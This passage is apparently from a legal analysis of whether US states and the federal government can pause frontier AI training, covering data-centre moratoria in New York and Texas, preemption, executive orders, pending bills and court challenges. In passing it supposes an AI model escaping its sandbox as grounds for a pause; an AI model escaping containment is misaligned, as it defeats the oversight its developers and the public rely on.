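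The order connects the pause to the State Environmental Quality Review Act. National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) explains that the state is preparing a general study of how data centres affect electricity, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities, and that the pause ends when the study is finished. Hochul has presented this as a one-year pause, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) finds no deadline in the order. *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (Kosek and Lee, 2026) reports that the final study is due within 12 months, but calls the one-year figure "a target".

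The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Officials would probably reject an AI developer's claim that its training site is a research facility, because the exemption would then cover many of the sites the order was meant to pause. Davis Polk also lists Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions, among the exempt bodies. An out-of-state company could argue that this favours a local competitor, but the argument is weak because the research exemption does not depend on where an institution comes from.

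No developer appears to have challenged the order in court. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it is unsettled whether Hochul has the authority to suspend permits and whether she has made new rules without the required procedure. A challenger could cite *Rapp v. Carey* (1978), in which New York's highest court struck down a governor's order that made thousands of state employees disclose their finances, because the legislature had not required the disclosure. State law also sets deadlines for the department to decide on permits, and a governor cannot normally suspend a statute. The state could answer that an application is not complete until its environmental review is far enough along, so most of the deadlines have not started to run.

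The legislature has passed a stricter bill, which would impose a one-year pause on state permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more. Enacting it would settle most doubts about Hochul's authority. The bill would also require data centres to produce their own energy, some of it renewable, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto it, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). On 2 December, supporters were still urging her to sign it at a rally covered in Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026).

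Hochul's order hardly limits training at present. At 1.4 kilowatts per Nvidia H100, a data centre just below the threshold could power about

50,000 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 36,000 chips

which could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 80 days. Existing data centres of any size can also keep training. The Associated Press (2026) notes that New York had not attracted the largest data centres anyway, so a developer that wanted to build one would probably have been looking at other states.

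### The pauses in Texas

Texas has far more planned data centres. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, which runs most of the state's electricity grid, to audit every data centre waiting for a connection before approving any more. ERCOT stopped its first group study of large new users that day. It also stopped approving power for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* (2026). Data centres already running could continue.

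Abbott's stated reason, in a letter from the Office of the Texas Governor (2026), was that some data centres had not answered a legally required survey about their water and power use. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) traces the regulators' role to Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law that required users of 75 megawatts or more to disclose information and, when the grid is short of power, to reduce their consumption. ERCOT also planned to ask the commission for a "good cause exception" because it was about to miss its own deadline for classifying projects.

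It is unclear whether these powers cover a general freeze. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that shortly before the pause, the regulators asked state lawmakers for wider authority over data centres. A developer would cite that request in court, though it does not prove that the regulators lacked the power to wait for an audit. No developer appears to have sued. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2023 that ERCOT shares the state's immunity from lawsuits and that complaints about it belong before the commission, so a developer would normally have to start with the commission, one of the bodies that imposed the pause.

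On 21 September, Abbott also ordered the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centres. Some construction permits went through anyway, and the agency shut down its electronic filing system so that staff could check paper applications, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency resumed normal reviews in mid-November. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that one of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre.

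The pause on grid connections had not publicly ended by 28 November. ERCOT was due to report its findings on 10 December, and the commissioners planned to discuss them on 17 December. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January and has promised to keep projects on hold until the legislature passes stricter rules.

A long pause in Texas would limit future training much more than New York's order. ERCOT had placed 204 projects, with a combined demand of 66.4 gigawatts, in its top category. Each gigawatt could power about 700,000 H100s, enough to finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about four days or one ten times larger in about 40. Many of these projects may never be built, and others will run existing models or have nothing to do with AI. Companies can also build outside ERCOT's territory, or generate their own electricity if they get environmental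 permits.

### Local building moratoria

Dozens of cities and counties also have moratoria on data centres, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts First-in-the-Nation Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). These moratoria generally rely on zoning, the power states give local governments to decide what people may build on a piece of land. The Supreme Court approved zoning in *Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), and courts often allow a short halt while officials write new rules. A local government normally cannot use zoning to decide what calculations a company performs in a building already approved as a data centre.

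WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan, says not a 'single tax* (2026) reports that the town of East Fishkill, New York, passed a three-year moratorium in June 2026, after residents learned of a possible one-gigawatt project. A moratorium of that length would be harder to defend than a short one, because New York courts expect a moratorium to be reasonable in length and to respond to a real problem, and three years is well beyond the one-year mark in *Tahoe-Sierra*. A landowner would have a stronger case if the town had done no planning work during the moratorium, or if the owner already had a permit and had spent a lot of money on construction.

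One town's moratorium mostly sends a project somewhere else, but developers will find it harder to relocate if more states act. At least 15 states besides New York were considering a ban or moratorium in October, WXXI News reported. In New Mexico, Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to pause new large projects by executive order on her first day, and legislators are discussing a moratorium of about 18 months, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026).

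These pauses are fairly safe under the dormant Commerce Clause so long as a state does not try to keep computing power for its own residents. In *New England Power v. New Hampshire* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that New Hampshire could not stop a company from selling its hydroelectric power to customers in other states. A state that allowed new data centres only if they served local customers would probably lose for the same reason.

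Even if every state halted data center construction, developers could shift existing chips from answering users' questions to training. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and normally trains on 30,000 of them, which is enough to finish a run of 10^26 operations in a little over three months. Moving another 30,000 chips to training would halve that time and require no permit.

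## Can the federal government override a state pause?

Congress could override a state's pause on AI training by passing a statute, but as of December 2026 it had not passed one. The President cannot override a pause by executive order. The Trump administration has spent a year trying other ways to stop state AI laws, and no court appears to have struck one down at its request.

### How federal law displaces state law

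The simplest way to override a state pause is express preemption, in which Congress passes a statute barring states from regulating a subject. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it barred states from regulating air fares, routes and services. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* compares that example with the administration's plans for AI.

Congress can also preempt state law without saying so. Under field preemption, if Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it seems to have left no room for the states, even a state rule that agrees with federal policy is invalid. Conflict preemption is narrower and applies when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued Honda under local law because her 1987 car had no airbag. The Supreme Court ruled against her, five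 to four, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints.

Suppose California bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP on chips in the state. A developer could comply with both that ban and a federal disclosure law by not training in California. To win on conflict preemption, it would therefore have to show that the ban obstructed a federal statute, and there may be no such statute.

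### Nuclear plants and uranium mines

In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a proven way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. Utilities challenged the law in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. The Court held that Congress had reserved nearly all regulation of nuclear safety for the federal government, but had let states decide whether they needed new plants and could afford them. California said its concern was economic, because plants with nowhere to put their waste might have to shut down, and customers would bear the cost. The Court accepted this explanation without looking for a hidden motive.

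The Court also said that a state moratorium "grounded in safety concerns" would have been invalid. Justices Blackmun and Stevens disagreed with that part and would have let a state ban nuclear plants because it thought them dangerous.

In the nuclear case, federal law occupied the field of safety because the Atomic Energy Act has federal regulators license reactors and set safety standards for them. No federal agency licenses AI training, and no federal statute sets a general safety standard for it. California could therefore pause training today and say openly that it was doing so for safety, which is the main reason to have a pause.

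That would change if Congress put a federal department in sole charge of the safety of training. California would then need another reason for its pause and would struggle to find a convincing one. It could point to electricity prices, but a limit of 10^26 operations is poorly suited to saving electricity, because it would not affect a much larger data centre that only ran existing models.

The utilities also argued that California was obstructing Congress's goal of developing nuclear power. The Court replied that Congress had not meant to promote it "at all costs". A court would probably give a similar answer to a developer that relied on the federal government's general support for AI.

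*Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) is more helpful to states. A company wanted to mine a large uranium deposit in Virginia, which had banned uranium mining. Federal law regulates the later steps of extracting uranium from the ore and storing the radioactive waste, but it leaves mining on private land to the states. The company argued that Virginia had banned mining because it feared the later steps, and so was really regulating nuclear safety.

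The company lost, six to three. Justice Gorsuch, writing for three justices, refused to investigate why Virginia's legislators had voted for the ban. He wrote that a challenger must identify a federal statute or constitutional text that displaces the state law, not "some brooding federal interest". Justice Ginsburg, also writing for three, voted to uphold the ban because Congress had left this kind of mining to the states. Chief Justice Roberts dissented because he thought a state should not be able to use its power over mining to control milling.

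Building a data centre is like the mining in this case because it comes before the activity that people fear. Even if Congress took over regulating the safety of training, a state could probably still refuse new data centres, so long as Congress had left land and local electricity supply to the states. New York's pause is even easier to defend because the state cites electricity, water, air and noise as its reasons, much as California cited the cost of nuclear waste.

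### Why an executive order is not enough

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which calls for a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". Bullock points out that the order does not and could not preempt any state law. Article VI gives supremacy to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, and a president's policy is none of these.

President Bush tried to enforce an international obligation without an act of Congress by telling state courts to reconsider the cases of some Mexican prisoners. In *Medellín v. Texas*, the Supreme Court let Texas refuse.

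The best precedent for the President is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had required insurers to disclose policies they sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. The Court struck the law down, five to four, because it interfered with compensation agreements the President had made with Germany and other countries. Government lawyers might argue that a state training pause similarly weakens the country against China. But that argument relies on a policy goal rather than an international agreement, and in *Medellín* the Court treated *Garamendi* as one of a narrow group of cases about settling claims with foreign governments.

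A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only if Congress has given it power over the subject. Much of the December order is an attempt to find an agency with that power, and the rest relies on lawsuits and federal funding.

### What has the order produced?

The order required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force. In January 2026, a Department of Justice memo created it and gave it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the President's policy. The Commerce Department was supposed to help by publishing a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department does not appear to have published the list.

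The Justice Department's main case so far is a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed on 9 April to block a Colorado law. The law required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in areas such as hiring and healthcare. xAI argued that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to change its Grok model's output, and would burden interstate commerce. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*. It argued instead that the law violated equal protection by requiring some discrimination and permitting more, since it exempted AI systems that companies use to increase diversity.

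No court ruled on any of this. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the state agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until a judge had decided whether to block it. On 14 May, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one based on giving people notice. The administration could reasonably count that as a success, but it set no precedent. The equal protection theory would also be useless against a training pause, because a compute threshold does not treat anyone differently by race or sex.

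A second case did reach a ruling. Minnesota banned AI tools that generate realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, again under the First Amendment, and the Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the judge refused to block the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the main reason was that xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed, and that the judge did not discuss whether the law was constitutional. xAI has appealed.

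Preemption was not the central issue in either case, as one would expect when there is so little federal AI law that could preempt state law. Bullock had also predicted that the task force would find few good targets, because a company hurt by a plainly preempted law could sue without the government's help.

The order's second tool is withholding federal money. Congress created a $42.45 billion programme in 2021 to extend broadband, and more than $21 billion of it may not be spent on construction. The order directs the Commerce Department to withhold that remainder from states on the "onerous" list, as far as the law allows. It also directs other agencies to consider withholding discretionary grants.

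States would have a decent case if Commerce did this. Congress set the formula for dividing the broadband money and did not mention AI laws. In November 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department could not make its grants depend on help with immigration enforcement, partly because Congress had not authorised the condition. But Bullock points out that the broadband statute protects Commerce unusually well. It exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. In suits under the statute, courts can overturn them only for something like fraud or misconduct.

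Commerce does not appear to have cut off funding to any state over an AI law, and without a list it has no states to cut off. If it did cut off a state, that state's training pause would remain valid, and the state would have to decide whether the pause was worth losing the money. California could probably afford to keep a pause, but a poorer state with many rural households might not be able to.

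The order's third tool is an FTC policy statement. On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to ask for comments on a draft. In it, the FTC argues that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FTC's theory is that such laws make AI systems give false answers, which would be deceptive under the FTC Act. Colorado had already replaced its law by the time of the vote, and the statement was still a proposal in late November.

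Even a final statement would not preempt anything by itself, although a company could cite it in court. Bullock doubts the theory, because the Colorado law banned only discrimination that was already unlawful and did not require any false output. As far as he knows, the FTC has never used its power over deception to override a state civil rights or consumer law. The theory applies even less to a training pause, because a company that stops training has not told its customers anything false.

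The last of these tools was to be a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rule setting a national disclosure standard for AI models, but the FCC does not appear to have proposed one. Its statute covers telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Lawrence Spiwak called an attempt to use the statute this way "a Quixotic exercise in futility", although he supports preemption. A disclosure rule would also be poorly suited to overriding a training ban, because it would govern what developers must publish and not whether they may train.

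The administration has had more success with a letter. In February the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from large developers. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A governor or legislator who wanted a training pause could expect a similar letter but would not be legally bound by it.

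### What would Congress's bills do?

Congress could override a state pause, which the executive order cannot do, and its members have tried several times. None of the proposals below has become law, and they would affect a state pause in very different ways.

| Proposal | State pause on training | State pause on data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban, House version (2025) | Almost certainly void | Probably valid |
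| Ten-year ban, final Senate version (2025) | Valid, but could cost the state broadband money | Probably unaffected |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft (June 2026) | Void for three years | Probably valid if it covers data centres generally |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced (July 2026) | Mostly valid | Valid |
| FRONTIER Act, planned revision (November 2026) | Valid | Valid |

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models or systems in interstate commerce. A ban on training plainly limits AI models. A state could have argued that an unfinished model had not yet entered interstate commerce, but that argument would have been unlikely to succeed. A pause on all large data centres would have been more likely to survive the bill, because it regulates buildings and power supplies rather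 than AI models.

The Senate turned the ban into a funding condition that would have bound only states accepting money from a new $500 million fund. A state could have kept its training pause by refusing the money. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the condition as well. Supporters have since looked for other bills to attach preemption to, including a package on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

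In March 2026, the White House sent Congress its own outline, asking it to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". This administration would surely consider a training pause an undue burden. But *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the outline would leave states their zoning laws, including the power to decide where AI infrastructure goes. Local moratoria on data centres would therefore probably survive. A statewide freeze on grid connections, like the one in Texas, would be less certain to survive because it is not zoning.

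The clearest threat to a state training pause is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. It would preempt for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", and it defines development to include training. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have to work out its limits. The phrase would clearly cover a state ban on training above 10^26 FLOP.

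California might try to get around the draft by banning the sale of models trained during its pause, since the draft leaves states some power over what happens after a model's release. The Supreme Court rejected a similar approach in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding to its rules for slaughterhouses, but California banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Court unanimously held that the sales ban was just another way of regulating slaughterhouses. California won the later pork case, *Ross*, because no federal statute blocked its law.

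A data centre pause would have a better chance of surviving under the draft, because a limit on every site above 50 megawatts does not specifically regulate AI development. A pause that covered only sites built for training AI would run a high risk of being overridden.

In a letter on 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states strongly opposed the draft, warning that companies would use it in court against a wide range of state laws. The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and put its frontier safety provisions in the FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

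Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act is much narrower than the June draft, but it has no time limit. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the section's targets. A plain six-month ban on training falls outside all three areas.

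The bill could still preempt some details of a state pause. Its part on audits covers any requirement related to catastrophic risk that makes training conditional on outside approval. California could not, without risking preemption, require a state inspector to certify a developer's safety plan before training resumes. It also could not make developers report the size of each training run in order to monitor catastrophic risk. It would have to enforce the pause with general investigative powers, such as subpoenas, which the bill does not restrict.

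A developer would probably add that the whole pause conflicts with the Act. The Act would let the commerce secretary suspend training when there is an imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer could argue, citing *Geier*, that Congress meant training to continue otherwise. This is a serious argument, but the text of the bill counts against it. The bill bars only federal officials, including the President, from using any other power to stop a model on that ground. That provision does not mention states, and the bill's sponsors chose to list the areas in which states must give way.

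The next version may resolve this in the states' favour. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would replace section 9 with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

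If federal law sets only a floor, someone has to decide which state laws are more protective. That could be difficult when federal and state audit rules differ in many details. It should be easy for a state ban on training, unless a developer can persuade a judge that the ban makes people less safe, for example by preventing the developer from training a model to find and fix security flaws.

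## How would the court challenges run?

A developer could probably get a first ruling on a training pause within weeks. A final ruling would take much longer, and a six-month pause would probably end first. The closest example is the six-month moratorium on deepwater oil drilling that the Interior Department imposed in 2010. A judge blocked it after 25 days, the department replaced it with a nearly identical one, and the appeals court never decided whether either was lawful.

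### Who can sue, and where?

A federal court will hear a case only from a plaintiff with standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. A developer that wants to begin a banned training run plainly has standing. It doesn't have to start the run and risk prison first, because courts will hear a challenge from somebody who intends to do what a law forbids and faces a credible threat of prosecution.

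Suppliers can sue too. Hornbeck Offshore Services and the other companies that challenged the drilling moratorium mostly ran supply vessels and shipyards, and some of them lost contracts when the rigs stopped. A chip maker whose customers cancelled orders could claim the same kind of injury. It could also cite *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge the EPA's approval of California's rules for car makers because the rules would reduce fuel sales. If developers only postponed their orders, the chip maker's injury would be harder to prove.

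A customer has a weaker claim against a training ban than against an order that turns off a model it already uses, because it would have to show that it would have bought access to a model that does not exist yet. A state could sue if the ban stopped its public university from training models. It could perhaps also sue over lost tax revenue from data centres, but the Supreme Court has become more cautious about suits based on indirect revenue losses, since almost any federal policy causes some.

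Most challenges to a federal pause would begin in a federal trial court. A San Francisco developer could choose the court there, the one in Washington, D.C., or probably one in Texas if the order stopped a run at its Texas data centre. It would naturally prefer the court whose appeals court had the most helpful precedents. Some disputes have to start elsewhere:

- A challenge to an FTC consumer-protection rule goes directly to a federal appeals court, within 60 days.
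- A claim for compensation above $10,000 from the federal government normally goes to the Court of Federal Claims.
- A claim that a governor exceeded her powers under state law belongs in state court, because federal judges cannot order state officials to obey state law.

A developer would normally sue the officials who enforce a pause. Presidents are not subject to the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), and states are generally immune from suit in federal court, but a judge can order a cabinet secretary or a state attorney general not to enforce an unlawful pause.

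### Asking a judge to stop the pause early

The developer would ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block the pause while the case continues. Under *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the developer must show that it is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. When the government is the defendant, judges consider the last two requirements together.

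Losing money is not usually irreparable harm, because a court can award damages later. But the APA does not allow damages against the federal government, so a developer could not use an APA suit to recover the $47 million that 30 idle days would cost by the earlier estimate. Some courts treat such losses as irreparable for that reason, while others want evidence that the losses threaten the business. A developer could also argue that it was falling behind its rivals. That argument works better against an order that stops one company than against a pause that stops all of them, although foreign developers could still catch up.

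*Winter* itself would help the government. Environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off California because the sonar could harm whales. The Supreme Court lifted the limits it was asked to review, holding that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed even a likely injury to the animals. Government lawyers would argue that preventing a catastrophic cyberattack similarly outweighs the months a developer would lose. A judge who thought the pause unlawful might still disagree, as the judge in the drilling case did.

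### Why the drilling moratorium failed

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began an oil spill that lasted almost three months. On 28 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells that already had permits. Hornbeck sued on 7 June. Judge Martin Feldman held a hearing on 21 June and blocked the moratorium the next day.

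Salazar had a better legal basis for halting drilling than any agency now has for an AI pause, because Congress had expressly allowed his department to suspend offshore operations that threatened serious harm. Hornbeck argued that a six-month halt to all deepwater drilling still went too far, but Feldman did not decide that point. He found that the department had probably violated the APA's ban on "arbitrary" and "capricious" action. Under this test, an agency has to examine the relevant evidence and explain how it leads to the decision. Judges may not substitute their own policy for the agency's.

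Feldman gave his reasons in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), decided in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana. The department's safety report discussed the dangers of drilling below 1,000 feet, but the moratorium applied from 500. Nobody had explained how long the proposed safety measures would take, or analysed the danger at the 33 wells. Feldman also saw no sign that the department had considered suspending individual rigs until they met the new standards.

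The report's summary also gave the impression that outside experts had endorsed the moratorium. But they had reviewed a draft with a narrower moratorium, and eight of them said publicly that they disagreed with a blanket ban.

Feldman asked whether all airplanes were a danger because one was. But in Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, David Guest, a lawyer for the environmental group, said that if a 747 crashed, it would be reasonable to ground the fleet until investigators knew why. Guest's argument is strongest when the aircraft share a design. An agency that wanted to stop every AI developer after one model escaped would therefore need evidence that the developers shared whatever caused the escape, such as a training method or a type of sandbox.

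The agency would also have to justify the pause's threshold and length. If its evidence concerned models trained with 10^27 operations, a pause starting at 10^26 would have the same weakness as the 500-foot line. It could defend six months by listing the tests it planned to develop and how long each would take. It should explain why containment rules or orders against particular developers would not be enough, and it should describe its experts' disagreements accurately. The agency has to put all this in the record before it decides, because judges generally disregard reasons that lawyers think of later.

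Congress does not have to compile such a file before passing a law, though it might still need evidence of danger to answer a First Amendment claim.

### Can an agency skip public comments?

A general freeze on training would be a rule, so an agency would normally have to publish a proposal, take comments, respond to the important ones and wait 30 days after publishing the final version. A developer could defeat the purpose by starting a 90-day run as soon as the proposal appeared and finishing before the freeze began. Mark and Scher warn more generally that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

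The APA lets an agency skip these steps for "good cause", when they are "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Courts read the exception narrowly, but they have accepted it for serious threats to safety. In *Biden v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court let health officials issue their vaccine rule without prior comments because they wanted it in force before the winter, even though they had taken two months to write it.

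If an agency issued a freeze a week after a model escaped, it would have a good chance of being allowed to skip public comment. If it waited five months and then claimed that it had no time for comments, a judge would want it to explain the delay.

An agency with authority over training could avoid this problem by taking comments in advance on a regulation that lets officials suspend dangerous runs, and then using that regulation in an emergency. Salazar was able to act quickly in 2010 partly because his department already had a similar regulation for offshore drilling.

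### Would the ruling protect every developer?

Until 2025, a judge who found a federal policy unlawful could often block it for everyone. That year, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. CASA* that federal courts probably lack the power to issue an injunction broader than the plaintiffs need. If one developer won an injunction against an act of Congress pausing training, other developers would generally still have to comply with the pause.

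This matters less for AI than for citizenship, because only a few companies can afford to train frontier models. Once a court let one of them resume training, the others would have a strong reason to sue and could copy most of its arguments. A trade association could also sue on behalf of its members.

An agency rule is different because the APA requires courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action. Courts have long taken this to mean they can cancel the whole rule, a remedy called vacatur. The Supreme Court left open in *CASA* whether the APA allows this. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) reports that several lower courts have since refused to apply *CASA*'s limit on universal injunctions to vacatur. Justice Gorsuch has questioned whether the APA allows vacatur at all, while Justice Kavanaugh has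 defended it. The law professor Nicholas Bagley, a critic of vacatur, thinks the question "seems to cry out for Supreme Court review", according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Court’s Injunctions Ruling Moves Focus to Administrative Law*.

A judge can also find a rule unlawful and leave it in force while the agency corrects it. The choice depends on how serious the agency's mistakes are and how much disruption vacating the rule would cause. The Ninth Circuit once left a defective environmental decision in place partly because vacating it might have caused blackouts. If an agency had good evidence of danger but had explained it badly, its lawyers could ask a judge to leave a training pause in force while the agency corrected the explanation.

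*CASA* may also help states. The Congressional Research Service notes that the majority described any injunction against a state statute as a form of irreparable injury to the state. A developer challenging a California pause would have to show harm that outweighs that injury.

### The second moratorium

Salazar announced on the day of Feldman's ruling that he would issue a new order. The government also appealed and asked the Fifth Circuit to suspend the injunction in the meantime. On 8 July a divided panel refused, but it said Salazar could try again if he showed that drilling had started or was about to. Officials would find it easier to show that AI training had restarted or was about to, because a developer can resume a run from its last saved copy of the weights.

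On 12 July, Salazar withdrew the first moratorium and issued another with the same scope, a longer explanation and more evidence. The injunction against the first moratorium had been in force for only 20 days, less than a quarter of a 90-day training run. It had done little for the drillers in that time. An official told industry representatives that another moratorium was coming, and one of them took this as a warning not to spend money on restarting.

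Feldman later held the department in contempt of court and awarded the companies about $530,000 in legal costs. The Fifth Circuit reversed that decision 2–1 in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013). Feldman had blocked the May order because the department had not explained it properly, and his injunction did not forbid a new order, even an identical one. Southwick added that it would have been "a very different case" if Feldman had found that the department lacked the power to impose the moratorium. Judge Elrod, dissenting, worried that the decision would encourage officials to find clever ways around court orders.

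An agency that lost only because of a poor explanation could therefore pause AI training again within weeks.

### When the pause ends before the case

Federal courts decide only live disputes, so they dismiss a case as moot once a ruling can no longer help anyone involved. On 29 September 2010, the Fifth Circuit dismissed the government's appeal because the moratorium that Feldman had blocked no longer existed. Salazar lifted the replacement moratorium on 12 October, a few weeks early, so the Fifth Circuit never reviewed Feldman's reasoning, and another judge would be free to reject it. A legal scholar who covered the case for Legal Planet had criticised the injunction from the start (*Fifth Circuit reverses Gulf of Mexico moratorium contempt ruling*, 2012).

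Courts make exceptions to mootness. Under the rule on voluntary cessation, officials cannot end a case just by withdrawing an order if they might issue it again. Courts can also decide a dispute that is "capable of repetition, yet evading review", meaning it ends too quickly for a full lawsuit and the same plaintiff can reasonably expect to face it again. The Supreme Court said in 2016 that even two years can be too short for a full lawsuit, so a six-month pause would easily be short enough. In the Fifth Circuit's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), Judge Dennis argued in dissent that both exceptions applied to the drilling moratorium. The majority thought neither applied to an appeal over an injunction that was already "legally and practically dead".

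After a pause ended, a developer that expected another one would have a good argument for continuing its case. A claim for compensation would also survive, because a court could still award money.

The Supreme Court sometimes blocks short orders before they expire. In August 2021, it stopped the CDC's last eviction ban 23 days after the agency issued it. But the Court was deciding an emergency request on limited arguments, and a training pause of two or three weeks could end before it acted.

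### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not go to court over the June 2026 order that made it turn off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, relied on Fable 5 and had Canadian developers working from Canada. It sued in Washington, D.C., on 23 June, 11 days after the order.

Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA and violated the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion's argument that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained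 after the fact".

The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the lawsuit was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on that question. Legion could have tried to continue the case, but as a customer it would have had to show that a similar order was likely to cut it off again.

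### Why export orders are hard to challenge

Legion's APA claim also faced a serious obstacle, because section 4821 of Title 50 exempts nearly everything the government does under the Export Control Reform Act from the APA's requirements for rulemaking and judicial review. Commerce can therefore issue an export order without taking comments, and a company generally cannot sue over a poor explanation. Feldman's reasons for blocking the drilling moratorium would not be enough to block an export order.

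A company can still claim that an order violates the Constitution. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a former CIA employee could not use the APA to challenge his dismissal but could bring constitutional claims, because Congress had not clearly ruled them out. A developer could argue that an export order punished it for its speech, or that the government should have given it a hearing.

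It could also argue that the order was *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the official's legal powers. The Supreme Court compared such a claim to "a Hail Mary pass" in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). The challenger generally has to show that the agency violated a specific prohibition in a statute, so a judge might think Commerce had misread the word "export" and still uphold the order.

Legion's best argument might have been that section 4817 cannot be used to control informational materials, which is at least a specific prohibition. A developer would have a better *ultra vires* claim if Commerce used export law to stop an entirely domestic training run.

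Section 4821 does not cover orders issued under other laws. If Commerce restricted training under IEEPA, a developer could challenge the department's action under the APA, though it could not use the APA against the President.

### Secret evidence and national security

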